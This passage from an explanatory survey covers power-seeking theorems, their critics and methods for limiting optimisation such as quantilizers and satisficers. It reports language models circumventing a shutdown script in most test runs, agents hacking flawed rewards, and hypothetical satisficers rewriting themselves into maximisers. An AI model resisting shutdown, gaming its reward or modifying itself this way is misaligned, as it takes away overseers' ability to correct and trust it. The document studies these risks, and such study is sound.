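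A different choice of features can weaken or remove the tendency to keep running. Suppose the only feature is whether the agent is on or off. Then one indicator rewards being on and the other rewards being off, so the indicators are evenly split, even if the agent could reach 1,000 states by staying on.

In another of Turner's examples, the features are the agent's coordinates. The left branch ends at (−1, −1) and the right branch at (1, 1). If the reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates and both weights are negative, the agent goes left. Swapping the weights leaves both negative, so the agent still goes left. The matching argument therefore fails, and the theorem makes no prediction here.

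Once a designer has chosen the features, the count therefore includes only the rewards that those features allow. A football-playing program rewarded for goals has to stay on the field, whichever team's goals earn the reward. A program rewarded for low electricity use may do best by switching off.

### Taking resources from somewhere the reward ignores

An agent can keep its options open by staying on and by acquiring resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a world divided into regions. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for each region, and some actions produce resources that it can use in other regions. The model addresses the hope that an agent with no interest in people would leave them alone.

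In the simplest example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose the two regions are a workshop with the bits 0000 and a garden with the bits 1010. The agent earns a point for each 1 in the workshop and is indifferent to the garden. If it uses only the workshop, it can burn two bits and change the other two, which earns 2 points. If it burns all four bits in the garden, it can change all four in the workshop and earn 4 points.

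Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version. If an agent can get at least as many resources from an ignored region as it uses to get them, and those resources allow a better result elsewhere than it could achieve without outside resources, then every optimal strategy takes some action in that region that produces resources. Caring a little about the region isn't always enough to protect it. If the agent could lose at most 1 point in the garden, the gain of 2 in the workshop would still be larger.

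With a threshold reward, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for having at least two 1s in the workshop, it can succeed without the garden. Some optimal strategies still burn the garden, but others leave it alone. With a threshold of three, the agent has to take energy from the garden. If changing a bit sometimes failed, spare energy would raise the probability of success even with a threshold of two, so the agent would again have a reason to burn the garden.

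In the same model, an agent trades with the people in a region if that yields more than taking their resources by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also argue that even if space has plenty of energy for everyone, an agent that gains from every extra unit would take energy from both space and the Earth, unless taking the Earth's used up more resources than it yielded.

That answer assumes a very powerful agent, and the model contains no people who resist. It also assumes that the agent finds the best strategy, that regions affect each other only through resources, and that the agent is not part of the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the results may have little bearing on the strategies a limited agent would find. Their theorems are best read as describing what an agent would do if it could work out how.

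### Whether the count predicts anything

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of this shows that AI agents are likely to disempower humanity. One objection is that an agent maximises its own reward, not a permutation of it. If an agent assigns 3 to being off and at most 2 to everything else, it shuts down, and the many permutations that would have kept it running don't affect its choice. They would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this with a person who helps an old woman across the street. The person could rob or hurt her in many ways instead, but having more ways to do so doesn't make the person more likely to choose one.

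The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If state A at the fork became ten such states, ten of the thirteen indicators would favour going there. If the number of states were good evidence of what an agent will do, designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is absurd. Counting features instead of states avoids this result, since all the sheep-counting could be a single feature, but the answer then depends on which features the designer rewards.

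Thorstad's other main objection is to the word "power". Turner and colleagues use it to mean an agent's ability to achieve its goals, which could include saving whales or helping people. An agent can keep its options open without controlling anyone. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

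Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to write good rewards, so we shouldn't assume a real system's reward is an arbitrary permutation. They also concede that they have no formal account of when seeking power disempowers others. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward without bad incentives. This is plausible for a simple indicator reward, because the problem doesn't depend on drawing a reward at random. For example, the cauldron reward that Mickey wrote gives the broom a reason to stay on.

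Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar offer a different reply, which Thorstad discusses in the paper on shutdown. Even if the designer's reward is good, training may not teach it to the agent. They assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward that leads to the right behaviour in the states it visited during training. In a new situation, each of these rewards that favours shutdown has a counterpart that favours staying on, in which the value of shutdown is swapped with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. With many such states and little discounting, most of these rewards favour staying on.

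Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. This is a good objection to assuming that training has no effect on behaviour in unfamiliar states. It doesn't show that what models learn about shutdown will generalise equally well, which is a question for experiments.

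Thorstad also argues that an agent that cares about human preferences can infer from a shutdown request that continuing may be dangerous, and stop. This argument holds for an agent that treats its reward as evidence of what people want, but an agent with a fixed reward for a full cauldron learns from the request only that someone may be about to switch it off.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim without counting states. Suppose an agent that stays on can choose to do nothing, and that this gives the same result as being off. Staying on then only adds to its options, and an agent that maximises expected utility can't do worse with more options, whatever its goal. The assumption that the results are the same fails if people respond to the shutdown itself, as when Mickey takes over the broom's work.

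Tarsney also proves that no ranking of options by power can predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals in every situation. In an example with four possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it choose one outcome to have probability 1/2 and gives each of the others probability 1/6. An agent with one outcome in its goal set prefers the second option, which succeeds with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. An agent with three outcomes in its goal set prefers the first, which succeeds for certain instead of with probability 5/6. Because the two agents prefer different options, no single ranking of the options by power predicts both choices.

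Predictions that an agent will seek power are more reliable when it could gain nearly absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal. Tarsney expects the argument to be much less useful for prediction in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. For example, if everyone ordering a pizza would happily accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each of them has complete power over the order.

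Thorstad's paper on shutdown also reviews tests on language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 circumvented the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over all other instructions cut its rate to 2%. A Google DeepMind team found in a follow-up that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. The models had an unfinished task and at first no instruction to accept the interruption, so the results fit an incentive to finish the task at least as well as a general preference for staying on.

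## Limiting how hard the agent tries

An agent that seeks the best attainable result has a reason to resist interruption whenever continuing could improve that result, even slightly. An obvious remedy is an agent that stops once a result is good enough. How well this works depends on what the "good enough" standard applies to.

### What "nine paperclips are enough" can mean

Suppose a designer wants nine paperclips, and let N be the number the agent makes. A reward for making at least nine leads the agent to maximise P(N ≥ 9). A reward of one point per paperclip, up to nine, leads it to maximise E[min(N, 9)]. The designer could also build a satisficer, which accepts any plan with E[N] ≥ 9.

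| Plan | P(N ≥ 9) | E[min(N, 9)] | E[N] | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine for certain | 1 | 9 | 9 | accepts |
| Ten with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 | accepts |
| Eight or nine with equal probability | 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | rejects |
| 10^101 with probability 10^−100, otherwise none | almost 0 | almost 0 | 10 | accepts |

The threshold reward and the capped reward both favour a certain nine paperclips over a 90% chance of ten, while the satisficer is indifferent. The capped reward ranks the third plan above the gamble on ten, because eight paperclips earn nearly as much as nine, but the threshold reward ranks it below the gamble. The last plan, which comes from a comment on Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, almost always produces nothing, but the satisficer accepts it because the prize is so large.

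Agents with the threshold or capped reward are still maximisers, so like the broom they gain by making a nearly certain result more certain. Armstrong's satisficer needs an expected total of only nine, so it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. But its rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan it chooses. It might take the first one it finds, or one that covers a continent in factories. A designer could tell it to pick a safe plan, but as another commenter points out, defining "safe" is probably as hard as writing a safe reward.

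### Whether satisficers become maximisers

Armstrong argues that a satisficer can easily meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser's expected reward is at least as high as a satisficer's, so if the satisficer could meet the target, the maximiser could too. Becoming a maximiser may also take less work than finding a good plan, since an agent that can edit its own program might only need to delete the part that makes it stop. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers ban every variant of this trick.

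The argument shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, but not that it ever needs to. A commenter called BruceyB gives an example in which it needs to. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn them down and get ten. Sally knows that she would take the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected total is then (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the show.

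This depends on the target, because if Sally wanted only 8.5 paperclips, she would already expect enough and have no reason to change. The rewrite is necessary only for targets above 8.5 and up to 9, since even a maximiser would fall short of a higher target. Other commenters reply that Sally could decide in advance to turn down the nine and keep to that decision. She would then act like a maximiser on this show, but in games where several strategies met her target, she could still settle for any of them.

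A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do the work, and the maximiser might carry on after the satisficer's target was met. Requiring the satisficer to keep its expected total above the target forever doesn't solve the problem. According to a reply under Armstrong's post, such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off on reaching the target, so that no bad news could lower its estimate.

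Satisficers can also favour keeping options open without becoming maximisers. At the fork in the earlier example, going left leads to final state A and going right leads to B, C or D. Suppose a satisficer picks at random among the final states that are good enough. If all four are, it goes right 75% of the time, although a maximiser would be indifferent. If exactly two are, it goes right half the time for the three possible pairs that include A, and always for the three that don't. It is more likely to go left than right only when A alone is good enough.

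Turner has proved a general version of this result, and Thorstad's objection to counting permutations of a reward applies to that version too. The result also depends on how the satisficer chooses. When both branches contain an acceptable state, a satisficer that first picks a branch by coin toss would go left half the time.

### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise form of satisficing called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over plans, such as how likely people are to use each one. It ranks the plans by expected reward and draws one at random from the top share q of the distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10%.

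Restricting the draw to this top share makes any one plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. For any harm C that is never negative, this gives

E[C] for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × E[C] for the base distribution.

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. Suppose people's plans for filling a cauldron have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one plan in a million floods the town, doing 100,000 units of harm.

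| Agent | Average chance of a full cauldron | Highest possible chance of a flood | Highest possible expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people | 0.5 | one in a million | 0.1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.95 | one in 100,000 | 1 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 0.995 | one in 10,000 | 10 |
| Maximiser | almost 1 | certain | 100,000 |

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.045 to the chance of a full cauldron but raises the limit on the harm tenfold. With q at one in a million, the quantilizer could choose the flood every time. A designer can get a similar guarantee by drawing ten plans from the base distribution and keeping the best, since this makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

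Indicator rewards can make the guarantee stronger. Suppose 30% of people's plans are certain to succeed, so they tie for first place. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines a quantilizer so that it draws from tied plans in proportion to their base probabilities. With any q below 0.3, it draws from all the successful plans, and each becomes at most 3.3 times as likely, however small q is. The stronger guarantee disappears if tiny differences in the probability of success break the ties.

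Quantilizers also offer an answer to Armstrong. If people would hand a task to a maximiser only once in a billion times, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100 million. This safeguard requires a good base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends Turner's result to quantilizers, and a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over outcomes would favour the larger branch of the fork. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely to be safe. It then raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from.

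MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected reward. Repetition is a problem because the factor of 1/q can apply at every choice. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual steps in a row, and people would take each step 1% of the time. People would cause the disaster once in 10^20 attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that chose separately at each step could cause it once in 10^10 attempts, and a 0.01-quantilizer could cause it every time.

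### When quantilizing helps

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the designer's true reward as U + I, where U is the written reward and I is everything it leaves out. If I is never positive, and averages at least −k over people's plans, a quantilizer's true reward is on average at least

E[U] − k/q,

where the average of U is over the plans the quantilizer draws from. Taylor proved that no strategy has a better guarantee in this case.

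The guarantee weakens if the written reward also leaves out benefits. Suppose half of people's plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average is 0, but a 0.5-quantilizer might keep only the harmful half, so that every plan it chooses has a hidden harm of 100. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, quantilizers have no guarantee, and the only safe strategy is to copy people exactly.

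Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A car had to get over a hill but earned reward for being far to the right. A hopping robot had to stay up and travel forwards but earned reward for leaning forwards. A pinball player earned the game's score, which it could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, an agent trained to maximise the flawed reward did well on that reward and badly on the real task.

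The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they beat the maximisers on every task. Compared with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse on the other two tasks. So most of their advantage over maximisers seems to have come from imitating people, not from selecting the best demonstrations. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee, and it wasn't the one where quantilizing helped most.

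Setting the quantilizer's cutoff, q, is another difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes q as given and leaves open whether an agent could adjust it as it learns. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a piece on risk-averse AI from Forethought, a research organisation.

### Aiming for a range

A satisficer's target has a minimum but no maximum. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), the designer sets both by specifying an interval, called an aspiration, and the agent's expected total must fall within it.

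The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could get from each state and after each action. It then picks an action by any method. If that action would make the expected total too high or too low, the agent picks a second action with the opposite effect and randomises between the two so that the average matches its aspiration. After acting, it adjusts its aspiration to suit the state it has reached and repeats the process.

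Suppose the aspiration is an expected total of exactly nine paperclips. A factory can make between 10 and 50, and a hand tool can make between 5 and 8. The agent can toss a coin to decide whether to make 10 with the factory or 8 with the tool.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total falls within the aspiration if the agent's model of the world is correct and some policy can meet the aspiration. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent can never return to an earlier one. A designer can satisfy the second assumption by including the time in the state.

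The guarantee covers only the average, so in the example the agent makes fewer than nine paperclips half the time. A heating system that aimed for an average of 20 degrees could choose 0 or 40 with equal probability. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest using the agent's freedom to choose actions to reduce the variance, to stay close to a trusted default policy, or to avoid states from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable. They propose using these safety measures to weight a random choice, and advise against maximising any of them.

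The upper limit gives the agent a reason not to build a maximiser that would make a million paperclips, because the expected total would be too high. But an upper limit on the probability of success can require an agent to fail on purpose. If a broom aims to fill the cauldron with a probability between 0.9 and 0.95, and its usual method works 99% of the time, it has to deliberately leave the cauldron empty in about 4% of runs. Raising the upper limit to 1 fixes this but makes the broom a satisficer again.

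An aspiration can also cover several indicators. For the robot with a vase in its way, the designer still has to think of the vase, but could then require the box to reach the bin with probability at least 0.9 and the vase to break with probability at most 0.01. If the direct route always breaks the vase, the robot must take the detour at least 99% of the time.

### Penalising variance

A designer might try to discourage extreme plans by subtracting a penalty for variance, so that the agent maximises E[N] − λ × Var(N) for some positive λ. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (Baier, Piribauer and Starke, 2024) describes an earlier proof that, under this objective, once the agent's total is high enough, the best policy is to collect as little further reward as possible.

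Suppose a machine makes either no paperclips or ten, with equal probability. If it makes ten, the agent can easily make one more. The eleventh paperclip would raise the average from 5 to 5.5, but it would also raise the variance from 25 to 30.25. This table compares four penalties, each with λ = 0.2:

| What the agent maximises | Stop at ten | Make an eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus 0.2 × variance | 0 | −0.55 |
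| Mean minus 0.2 × semi-variance | 2.5 | 2.475 |
| Mean minus 0.2 × average distance from the mean | 4 | 4.4 |
| Mean minus 0.2 × average shortfall below nine | 4.1 | 4.6 |

With the variance penalty, the agent does not make the eleventh paperclip. If it could destroy paperclips, its best move would be to destroy five of the ten, raising its score to 1.25. A semi-variance penalty, which counts only results below the mean, can cause the same problem, because a better good result raises the mean and leaves the bad result further below it. Baier and colleagues show that for every λ, there are problems in which a semi-variance penalty makes the agent avoid further reward after a good start.

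The average distance from the mean grows less steeply than the variance. Baier and colleagues prove that if the penalty is based on this distance and λ is at most one half, an agent with a high enough total can go back to collecting as much as possible. A larger λ can bring the problem back. Penalizing final totals below a fixed level also avoids the problem.

These penalties address the risk of a bad result, not excessive effort. With a variance penalty, an agent that has done well may work hard to avoid further reward. Penalties that fix this still leave the agent trying to get more reward.

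### Limits on time and planning

A limit on time is simpler. A robot that has ten steps to put a box in a bin gains nothing from a helper that takes twenty steps to build. But the robot can still act unsafely within those ten steps, since rewiring the scale might take only two. A tight deadline can also encourage gambling, as it did for the courier. A limit on resources has similar gaps and, unlike a penalty for using them, gives the agent a reason to get around it.

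*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting optimisation in general would probably reduce performance too much, because it would weaken useful planning along with harmful planning. It describes limiting how far ahead the agent plans as more promising. The developer trains the agent only on outcomes within a set horizon, so training doesn't reward the early steps of a scheme whose benefits come later. The agent could still learn tricks that succeed within the horizon.

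The same document cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who gave language-model agents a short horizon and feedback on whether an overseer approved of their actions. The agents avoided multi-step reward hacking, including on a programming task that involved tests.

### How much optimisation is too much

Marklund and colleagues' information theorem suggests that a simple proxy reward is dangerous to give a highly capable agent, but they also prove that a less capable agent can make good use of one. They compare against the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. The untrained robot that falls over follows roughly this kind of policy.

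Several policies may tie for best in this sense, and P₀ is the distribution that makes them all equally likely. The limited agent chooses a distribution P over policies that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P‖P₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the information bound. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. When it is close to zero, the agent behaves much as P₀ would, and as it rises the agent becomes more like a maximiser.

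According to the theorem, called Goldilocks' law, any limit on the information in the proxy reward, however strict, still allows a proxy reward that, combined with some λ above zero, gives a higher true value on average than the best uninformed policy. The theorem requires only that the policies in P₀ have some chance of differing in true value, since otherwise the agent would gain nothing by choosing between them.

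To see why the pressure matters, suppose P₀ covers a million plans. Half have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. The rest have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0, except for one ruinous plan with a true value of 0 and a proxy reward of 10. The agent multiplies each plan's probability by e^(λ × proxy reward) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the ruinous plan | Average true value |
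|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 54% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 99% | 0.005 |

A little optimisation improves the outcome, but too much makes it far worse than no optimisation would. The theorem proves that a suitable λ exists for some proxy reward, but it doesn't give a method for finding that λ or for checking whether the designer's own proxy reward works. If the ruinous plan had a proxy reward of 20 instead of 10, the average true value at λ = 1 would be about 0.002.

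Cautious testing might not reveal the danger. At λ = 0.5 the agent chooses the ruinous plan only about once in 9,000 runs, so a designer who saw good results might well double the pressure, and then double it again. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation because nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful. But if they are right, designers can't calculate where to set that limit.

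A 0.1-quantilizer would do better in this example, with an average true value of almost 0.6. It can make the ruinous plan at most ten times as likely, however high that plan's proxy reward is, while the other method's multiplier has no such limit.

Developers already use rough versions of these limits. Marklund and colleagues mention stopping training early and keeping a language model close to its pretrained version. They add that both methods limit how useful the system can become.

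Adding randomness isn't enough by itself. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned simple grid-based safety tests into text tasks, each with a reward visible to the model and a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. Even without further training, models scored well on the visible reward and worse on the hidden measure. Training on the visible reward widened the gap in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because they settled on a rewarding strategy before finding a safer one. Entropy regularisation, which encourages varied choices, did not solve the problem. A quantilizer that used such a model as its base distribution would have the same weakness, since its guarantee only limits how much worse it can be than that model.
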